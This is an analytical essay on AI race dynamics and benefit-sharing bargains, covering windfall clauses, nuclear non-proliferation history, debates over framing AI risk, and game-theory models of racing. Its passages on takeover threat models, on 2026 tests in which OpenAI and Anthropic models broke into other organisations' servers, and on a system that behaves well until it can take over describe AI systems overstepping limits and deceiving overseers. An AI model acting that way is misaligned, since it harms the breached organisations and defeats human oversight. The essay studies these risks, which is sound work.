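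Another worry is who would control the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a chief executive who now has a few percent of the profits to spend could end up directing perhaps half of them. Executives couldn't spend the money on themselves, but they could use it for political causes, so winning might become more attractive to the people who decide how fast to develop AI. This objection is strong against a clause that lets a company choose where its donations go, but weaker against the version that O'Keefe and colleagues prefer, in which the money goes to a separate distributor with protections against improper influence.

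### Benefits in exchange for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, later proposed a bargain between states in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). A group of countries, initially the United States and its democratic allies, would make three commitments. Each would regulate its own frontier AI companies to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All of them would act together to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of countries that stayed outside the group.

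The commitments support one another. The shared benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the restrictions on outsiders stop a country from profiting by refusing to regulate. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. This was a serious threat in 2024, because the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips.

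O'Keefe acknowledged that nobody knew how to check compliance at an acceptable cost, and that states might be lenient towards companies that served their military aims. He left open whether China should join, but warned that if China succeeded in building its own chip industry, the arrangement would be seriously weaker without China as a member.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes the general form of such a bargain. A leading country could offer other countries AI benefits on condition that they follow common safety standards. It could also promise them a share of its gains if they stay out of the race, which would make losing less bad for them. A country with little chance of winning might then do better by cutting its investment than by taking a dangerous gamble.

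The effect of sharing depends on what the leader shares. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between financial proceeds, access to finished AI systems, and the resources for building them, such as chips, data and expertise. Sharing technology could backfire by narrowing the gap between leader and laggard, leading a country that had no hope of winning to decide it has a chance.

### Amodei's carrot and stick

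Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the prize at length, although he had previously talked mostly about the danger. He had been wary of the subject because he thought markets would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while avoiding the risks depended more on what people chose to do. He also worried that the head of an AI company who talked about benefits would sound like a propagandist or a prophet. He wrote the essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people, and that they also needed to see an outcome in which everyone gained if they were to set aside their quarrels.

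This is close to Drexler's reasoning, but the strategy Amodei endorsed in the same essay is more combative. Transformer traces this "entente strategy" to a draft from RAND, an American research organisation. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead by denying its rivals chips. The coalition would use its military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology.

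According to Transformer, authoritarian countries would have to become liberal democracies to receive the benefits. Amodei's own wording was slightly milder. He wanted adversaries to conclude that they would do better to give up competing with democracies. Either way, they would have to concede much more than they would by following a safety standard. China would have to accept lasting military inferiority in exchange for benefits that the coalition could later withdraw.

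Pressuring a rival may also undermine a bargain before anyone offers it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies have impeded progress towards an international safety framework. Amodei could reply that China would have no reason to bargain with a coalition that had no lead. But his strategy requires the coalition to win most of the race first, so it seems better suited to recruiting undecided countries than to slowing the main competitors.

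### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe and Amodei looked to nuclear history, in which governments tried several versions of this exchange. The first, which failed, was a plan that the American representative Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, starting with uranium mines, and would promote peaceful uses. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations.

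The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and destroyed before it accepted the Baruch Plan's controls, and it refused to give up its Security Council veto. It was also working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any offer. But the plan presented both a terrible danger and a prize for everyone, and these weren't enough to secure an agreement. It asked the Soviet Union, the weaker power, to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States kept its weapons, and to trust that the United States would disarm later.

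Dwight Eisenhower tried a more modest exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. After describing how destructive nuclear arsenals had become, he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. None of this required the United States and the Soviet Union to become friends. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that companies from both countries competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements.

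The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the exchange into law. In Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits countries to helping if they can. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but they promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament.

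In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. The treaty deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much its promise of peaceful nuclear technology contributed. Many countries already had American or Soviet protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Joining the treaty also did not guarantee compliance. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

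A more basic objection is that the peaceful half of the bargain helped countries towards the bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The deal predated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never signed, so the episode is better evidence against Atoms for Peace than against the treaty's inspections.

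In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that civilian assistance makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will work.

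Other researchers reached different conclusions. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined especially sensitive help, such as bomb designs and plants for making weapons-grade material, and found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Miller accepted that these programmes improve technical ability, but argued that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

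Fuhrmann counted assistance agreements and Miller looked at energy programmes, so their findings can both be right. Some governments may also have asked for civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. Kroenig's and Miller's findings suggest that a bargain over AI should withhold the most sensitive technology and supply the rest as a continuing service, so that a country that cheats has something to lose.

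### Can countries share AI's benefits without its dangers?

Ordinary reactor fuel and bomb material are both uranium, but the fuel is not enriched enough to explode, so inspectors can look for a physical difference. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because a model that can help design medicines may also be able to help design pathogens. O'Keefe also points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Restricting chips would therefore sacrifice more benefits, but there are also many more benefits to share.

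Money is the safest thing to share, although a government could spend it on chips. Access to a finished system over the internet is also fairly safe, since the provider can block dangerous requests and cut off users who break the rules. Handing over a model's weights is much riskier because nobody can take them back. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect shared chips or weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

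The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This would share many of the benefits without adding another competitor. It might also leave the recipients dependent on the United States, and some of them want to build and control AI themselves. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a provider that forbids a country from developing competing models. Such a condition would help prevent a race, but a government seeking technological independence would have good reason to reject it.

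The safest forms of sharing are therefore often the ones recipients have most reason to distrust. A provider that runs the system itself can block dangerous uses, but it can also cut off a hospital's access during a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be worse off than before if the provider withdrew them. Recipients may also remember earlier disappointments. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes for sharing benefits fell short of their lofty aims.

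### Promises to share later

Bargains over AI often require one side to hold back now in return for benefits that will mostly arrive later, when the leader may no longer need that side's cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to keep in this respect, because countries without the bomb could receive technical help while they complied and could leave on three months' notice if the bargain broke down. If a country gave up its frontier AI projects, its right to leave might be worthless once a rival had built superintelligence.

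A winning company could also be tempted not to pay what it promised under a Windfall Clause. Bova and colleagues show that companies will often still want the clause after they learn who is ahead, because it makes the rest of the race safer. But once a company has won, paying brings it no further safety. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

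OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. It had capped shareholders' returns, with profits above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. In its 2025 restructuring, before any enormous profits had arrived, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the company, so OpenAI did not abandon sharing altogether.

Payments that start early would give the other parties some protection. O'Keefe and his co-authors included the 1% rate partly so that companies would get used to paying while the sums were small, and so that a court would have evidence that the companies had meant to be bound. States could similarly exchange each stage of restraint for immediate benefits. A country could then discover that its partner was cheating while there was still time to restart its own programme, although the temptation to seize a decisive strategic advantage would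 remain.

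## The case for dropping one half of the message

A bargain that trades restraint for benefits only works if the parties believe in both the danger and the prize. Many people who write about AI think speakers should stop presenting the two together. Some would drop the prize, because they think nobody could collect it. Others would drop the catastrophe, to focus on harm AI already does or because they think alarm does more harm than good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both halves exaggerate AI's power. Most of this advice about wording rests on a prediction about AI, and is usually only as good as that prediction.

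### Nobody wins

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, wrote a 2023 article for TIME called *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, two enemies can spend a fortune on weapons and end up where they began, but either would lose by stopping, and one could in theory get ahead and win. Grace argued that with AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case either side would lose by hurrying.

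Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on facts that the phrase "arms race" leaves out. Grace listed several, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one developer's safety work protects everyone else, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She preferred the image of a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that someone else might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully himself.

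Companies and governments are racing to build advanced AI, which shows that they believe the prizes are worth winning, but they could be wrong. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In her main image, rival cities each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so the neighbours' rush to bring one in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest.

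Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on coordination, since they presume their rivals can't be persuaded. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the rivals' interest. If the rivals are mistaken in thinking it is, somebody might talk them out of racing.

Grace leaves open what is inside the horse, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that current techniques don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. On this account, engineers normally solve such problems by trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence would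 leave no chance to try again. The operators at Chernobyl had safety manuals, which they neglected, and a reactor that physicists understood. AI developers have no such manuals or understanding. Good intentions wouldn't help, because an AI doesn't automatically take on the preferences of whoever builds it.

This argument is attractive because it works on selfish people. A government that accepted it would have no use for a superintelligence even if its rival were cheating, so it could hold back without trusting the rival. It would still have to worry about a rival that didn't accept the argument, and might consider using force to stop that rival.

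That conclusion requires near certainty that even careful developers would fail. Aschenbrenner's plan for a healthy American lead assumes that the danger depends on how the race goes. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote in Situational Awareness. If careful developers would probably succeed where careless ones would fail, it matters a great deal who gets there first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that careful developers would almost certainly fail too, so a lead of a few months wouldn't help.

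Few researchers have been that confident. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 of them, nearly half put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. But a politician could take even that alarming figure to mean there is a good chance of winning. Grace's own argument holds up better because it requires only that the risk rise steeply with speed. It also applies to Aschenbrenner's case, since everyone in the ice analogy thinks their rival, Bob, is the careless one.

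Some prominent researchers moved towards the gloomier view during 2026. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. In November, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Such a pause would delay the prize, but calling for it doesn't deny that the prize exists.

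Campaigners who say nothing about benefits may lose their listeners' trust. AI companies talk about cures and new products, and many people already find chatbots useful. A speaker who mentions only the danger can seem uninformed, or seem to be hiding the benefits people would give up under the speaker's proposal. Someone with a fatal disease has a particularly good reason to ask about those benefits.

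In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring them about as fast as possible. But they reject the idea that the choice is "now or never." They concede that if superintelligence were safe, some patients would die because of a delay, but they expect it to kill those patients along with everyone else. In the meantime they recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines, AI built narrowly for medical research, and preserving the brains of people who die until medicine can revive them. Many patients would find little comfort in the last suggestion, but the general answer is reasonable. Grace's thin-ice analogy also has riches on the other side. In practice, Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares drop the winner-take-all prize and keep a shared one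 that arrives later. Their position is closer to OpenAI's 2018 Charter than the title of the book suggests.

### Present harms instead of extinction

In September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Natasha Lennard responded in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that apocalypse and redemption were two endings to one story, which left out the data centres, the AI weapons and the executives' growing fortunes. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She thought people could waste a lot of time guessing whether the executives were sincere.

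Lennard's argument assumes that extinction and present harms compete for a limited amount of attention. A later section describes experiments that tested this assumption. Her own examples count somewhat against it, since the movements against data centres and classroom AI grew during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings. She could reply that they would have grown faster without the warnings. Some remedies would also serve both causes. For example, a regulator with the power to inspect a frontier lab could look for discrimination and for signs of a system escaping control.

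Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give similar advice for nearly the opposite reason. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously but don't think most people will act on warnings about it, and they name three psychological barriers to acting.

People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their worldview, so they play down or reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book attracts attention and then triggers this defence.

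People also underestimate exponential growth. In the old story, a ruler agrees to give one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, doubling the number for each square after that, and ends up owing more rice than he could ever have. An intelligence explosion depends on the same kind of growth, so it seems unrealistic to people who have no feel for exponentials.

The third barrier is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* give people a reference point, but they also make the subject feel like entertainment.

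Trippenbach and colleagues connect these barriers to a puzzle in the polls. About 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet they rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. When the public doesn't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves. So the paper recommends talking about children and jobs to create "policy demand" for rules on AI. The results of the paper's own message test, which a later section covers, also support this approach.

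The barriers are not equally convincing. The evidence for terror management theory looks weaker since Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed in 2022 to reproduce one of the theory's central effects. The 1983 television film *The Day After* also fits the theory poorly. It showed Americans dying in a nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it changed public opinion and policy. They argue that it succeeded because the danger was familiar, since viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is a good explanation, but it implies that people can face a message full of death when the danger is familiar enough. The main obstacle for warnings about AI would then be unfamiliarity.

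Loss of control became more familiar in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, and how three Anthropic models broke into three other organisations during tests. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025, before these events, so their advice may already be somewhat out of date, although a break-in at a technology company is still far from most people's lives.

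A bigger worry is that the public would demand the wrong rules. Fear for children might lead to age limits on chatbots, and fear for jobs might lead to retraining schemes. A frontier lab could comply with all of these while handing its research over to AI systems. Trippenbach and colleagues expect attention to spill over into structural measures against AI risks in general. That could happen if legislators set up an agency and later widened its powers. Such spillover seems much less likely to help between countries, because a government can protect its own teenagers from chatbots whatever its rival does, and so has little reason to ask that rival for a treaty. The message that works best on voters might therefore do little for the coordination that a race between states requires.

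### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would drop both halves of the message, the catastrophe and the enormous prize. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They objected to both utopian and dystopian visions because these treat AI as something like a separate species. They also thought the usual idea of superintelligence was incoherent.

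Their main argument is about speed. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations slowly learn to use the products. Each stage has its own limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain in which AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Society therefore has many chances to intervene and need not worry so much about how fast the models improve.

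If that is right, there is much less to race for. A country that trains the best model six months early still has to reorganise its hospitals, factories and army around it while its rival trains a similar model. There is also less reason for emergency measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting dangerous models would take ever more intrusive controls, because adversaries can match the leading models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They would instead put the effort into resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. They admit that the US government is not very good at this kind of patient work.

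However, a smaller prize doesn't have to mean a smaller danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's essay as a reply to boosters and doomers. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that attackers needn't wait for organisations to adapt. Someone could therefore reasonably expect both modest economic gains and a serious catastrophe.

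The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, disputes the picture more broadly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that the idea of superintelligence is nearly meaningless, and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning its goals.

Progress in 2026 favoured the AI Futures Project's view on the speed of invention. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the "avalanche" in the title of Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Early in the year Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He reasons that AI will make similar advances in AI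 research. As evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, he cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic.

Narayanan and Kapoor have adjusted their position without giving it up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They also argue that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle in society. AI might discover drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reformed them.

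Software is the best test so far of whether this matters. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need programmers and ship only moderately faster. Vinsel (2026) likewise finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up AI in an ordinary, even boring, way. A year of astonishing results in mathematics doesn't refute these observations, but slow adoption is weak evidence of what AI systems might do inside the labs that build them.

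The break-ins of July 2026 are harder to reconcile with the theory. They happened during testing, and one of the OpenAI models involved had not been released, so the harm came before deployment in the ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people had disabled some of the guardrails and that better security would have stopped the attacks. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons to watch development closely, which was less important in the original theory.

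Narayanan has moved some way towards accepting this. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. He adds in a note that people keep control by staying involved in enough of the process, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power developers use. Yudkowsky and Soares would want far stricter rules, but all three now worry about AI improving itself.

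### Keep the prize and calm people down

Others would keep describing AI's benefits and stop frightening people. Marc Andreessen gave an exuberant version of this message in a 2023 manifesto that called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone." *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the manifesto as an example of how extravagant such writing can be. Andreessen also argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would be true of a safe superintelligence, so their disagreement with him is almost entirely about whether superintelligence would be safe.

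The view has had influential supporters in Washington. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, said that the doomers' story had failed. He argued that they had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. That judgement now looks mistaken, given what AI systems did in 2026. Sacks's observation about the leading models is still a reasonable point against a decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't address loss of control, since several equally capable systems could all escape.

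When warnings returned to the front pages in September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The argument that alarm is harmful doesn't depend on whether companies warn out of self-interest, which a later section considers, because sincere people can also frighten a government into bad laws.

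The history of encryption is good evidence for that argument. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the US government feared that encryption would hide criminals, so it restricted exports, proposed back doors into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had stayed, the public would have lost something valuable without knowing it. But Kapoor and Narayanan use the example to argue for investment in defences, which politicians are unlikely to fund if everyone tells them there is no danger.

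One can also object to the alarm without dismissing the danger. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but the September debate "absurd and irresponsible."

Sacks does propose a safeguard, which is to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than a system of government approvals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works for harms like those from a faulty medical chatbot, where victims can sue and a company can pay. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Still, lawsuits over small failures could well make companies more careful before a large one, if the small failures come first and resemble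 it.

Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. This fits his view that safety is the developers' responsibility. But a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to overtake it, and neither a promise of benefits nor a threat of lawsuits removes that problem.

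## Whether a larger prize cancels a larger danger in the incentive to race

Warnings about AI give labs and states a reason to hold back, while promises about AI give them a reason to hurry. If speakers make both the danger and the prize sound bigger, the two reasons might cancel out, leaving everyone about as eager to race as before. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this. In the simplest model of the race, the two reasons do cancel out if both stakes grow in proportion. But once a rival is sure to build advanced AI, the harm a disaster would do no longer affects the decision, although the prize still does.

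### A race between two players

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, describes a race between two players, who could be countries or companies. Each decides whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that wins the race and keeps control of its system gains W, and the loser loses the same amount. Whoever builds has a chance q of losing control, in which case both players lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters, because it can stop the other.

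These assumptions give each player the following average payoffs:

- If it builds alone, it gets (1 − q)W − qD.
- If only its rival builds, it gets −(1 − q)W − qD.
- If both build, it gets −qD, because its chances of winning and losing balance out.

If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W > qD, that is, only if q < W/(W + D).

Below the threshold, a player does better by building even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. It also does better by building if the rival builds, because it then has an even chance of winning instead of certainly coming second. Both players therefore build, although both would prefer that neither did, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Above the threshold, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so the game is a stag hunt.

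If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = 9), the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If the prize triples and the disaster stays the same, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%. A 20% chance of disaster lies between the two, so the larger prize changes the game:

| Outcome, with q = 20% and D = 9 | Payoff if W = 1 | Payoff if W = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | −1.0 | +0.6 |
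| Both build | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −2.6 | −4.2 |

Neither player wants to be the only one building for the smaller prize, but a player gains by building alone for the larger one, so a treaty would then need penalties as well as inspections.

Multiplying W and D by the same factor doesn't change the threshold, so a speaker who makes victory sound three times better and disaster three times worse has not changed the game. Saying that disaster is more likely raises q but not the threshold, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if the disaster sounds no worse.

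*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who had written that deterrence could not work for AI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The post points out that this would be true only if the disaster were no worse than victory was good. It treats a ratio of nine to one between the harm and the benefit as conservative and 99 to one as plausible, and the latter would lower the threshold to 1%. One reader replied that victory might be as good as extinction is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe as it liked. Few governments plan on that scale, but a person who took the grandest promises about AI literally might come close to an even ratio.

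The ratio matters a great deal for people with middling estimates of the danger. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of disaster is at or above the threshold when W is 1, but at or below it when W is 3. He could therefore move from one game to the other without changing that estimate, just by placing a higher value on what the winner gets.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because it is based on what a player would do if its rival held back, and in that case the player can't lose to that rival. So even if a rival's victory would be terrible, it doesn't follow that no agreement could hold. But the worse it would be to lose, the more confident a player has to be that its rival will hold back.

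### How much trust restraint requires

The post ends at the threshold, noting that above it the hard part is verification and assurance. Its model can be extended to ask how much assurance the players would need. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Whatever the rival does, building improves a player's chances in the contest, by an amount worth (1 − q)W. It adds danger worth qD only if the rival would otherwise have held back, because a rival that builds brings the same danger anyway. Holding back is therefore at least as good as building when

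p ≥ (1 − q)W / (qD).

At q = 20%, D = 9 and W = 1, a player has to think its rival at least 44% likely to hold back. If W is 2, it has to be 89% sure. In general, doubling the prize doubles the trust required. The table shows the effect for several levels of danger, again with D = 9:

| Chance of disaster | Trust needed if W = 1 | Trust needed if W = 2 | Trust needed if W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |
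| 20% | 44% | 89% | Restraint fails |
| 30% | 26% | 52% | 78% |
| 50% | 11% | 22% | 33% |

A prize can thus badly harm coordination without turning the race into a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that suspect each other might reach 44% confidence with satellite photographs and a few inspections, but reaching 89% would probably require much more intrusive checks.

The less a player trusts its rival to hold back, the less the danger deters it from racing. At p = 0, the danger gives it no reason to hold back, however terrible the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect". In its model, racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone's survival is at risk. The post is more hopeful because it allows for a rival that would hold back. The disagreement is largely about whether players can affect each other's choices, which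 a treaty is meant to let them do.

Fear of losing also raises the trust required. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is instead three times as bad, the required trust rises from 44% to 62%, with W = 1 and q = 20%. So a speaker who dwells on permanent subjection to China makes restraint harder, even without exaggerating what America would gain by winning.

A reward for mutual restraint has the opposite effect. Suppose that both players receive a benefit B if neither builds, for example through one of the proposals for sharing AI's benefits. The formula becomes

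p ≥ (1 − q)W / (qD + B).

With W = 2 and B = 1, the required trust falls from 89% to 57%. The level of danger above which a bargain is possible also falls, from about 18% to 9%.

However, the benefit has to depend on restraint. Suppose instead that a safe superintelligence would bring both players cures and wealth worth 2, whoever built it, on top of the winner's prize of 1. Building alone would then be as attractive as a winner's prize of 3 would make it, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. Telling a government that superintelligence will benefit all humanity may make it less afraid of coming second, but also gives it a reason to build. Benefits from narrower AI systems avoid this problem, because rivals could develop those systems together while holding back from superintelligence.

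*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes sharing the prize after a race instead. In its model, if the shared portion is large enough, the winner no longer takes all and the incentive to race to disaster disappears. The two-player model gives a similar result. If an agreement halved the stakes from W = 2 to W = 1, the required trust would fall from 89% to 44%, a slightly larger drop than a reward of 1 for mutual restraint produces. The players would have to believe that the winner would actually share, which is the usual weakness of such promises.

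The same work argues that legal liability could help even against existential risk, although nobody would be left to sue after extinction. A company about to release a system can't know in advance whether an alignment failure would be moderately harmful or kill everyone, and both kinds have the same cause. Measures it takes to avoid paying damages for moderate failures would therefore make extinction less likely too. The argument is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over.

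### When one assumption enlarges both stakes

W, D and q are separate numbers in the two-player model, but in reality one belief about AI can change all three. Katzke and Futerman build *The Manhattan Trap* around this point. They start from the advocates' assumption that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow from it.

A system able to defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would be worse than losing control of a weaker one. Losing control would also be more likely. A decisive advantage requires a very fast leap in capability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on far stronger ones.

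The same assumption makes rivals more likely to attack preventively, because a superintelligence could end even a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate. A state could avoid such an attack if its rivals had not realized what superintelligence could do, but then it would have less reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the buildings and power supply would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

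Katzke and Futerman also worry that an American victory could end American democracy. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners.

Together, these arguments suggest that it is hard to enlarge the prize without enlarging the danger. They do not prove that the danger grows faster, which the two-player model requires. If a decisive advantage tripled both W and D, the threshold would not change. Katzke and Futerman's argument also requires q to rise, and they decline to estimate how likely a loss of control would be.

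In their example, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how much it trusts China. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, because the risk of losing control is the smaller of the two. A treaty that brought the chance of Chinese defection below 10% would reverse the decision.

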